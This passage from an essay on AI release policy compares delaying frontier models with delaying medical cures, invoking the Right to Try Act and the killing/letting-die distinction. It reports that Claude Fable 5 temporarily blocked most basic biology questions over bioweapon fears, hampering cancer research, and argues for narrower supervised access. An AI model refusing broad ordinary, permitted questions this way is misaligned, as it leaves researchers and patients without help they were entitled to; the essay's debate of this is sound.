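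That is a good reason to count old people's lives fully, but it doesn't follow that a delay wrongs them. The American Right to Try Act of 2018 lets people with life-threatening diseases who have run out of approved treatments ask a company for a drug that has passed only phase 1 trials. Those patients mainly risk their own lives, whereas a patient who wants a frontier model released before its safety tests are finished is asking billions of other people to share the risk.

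Many people also believe that killing someone is worse than failing to save them. This favours caution, because a company that releases a lethal AI kills people, whereas patients who die waiting for a cure are killed by disease. But a government that delays a cure stops someone else from helping, rather than merely failing to help, and it owes the patient a good reason.

A large enough danger to other people would be a good reason to delay cures, but only for as long and as broadly as safety requires. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it temporarily blocked most basic questions about biology because it feared that people would use the model to make biological weapons. Pierson points out that this made the model less useful for cancer research than its weaker predecessors. Giving vetted cancer laboratories supervised access would have spared patients much of the wait while keeping the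 restriction on everyone else.
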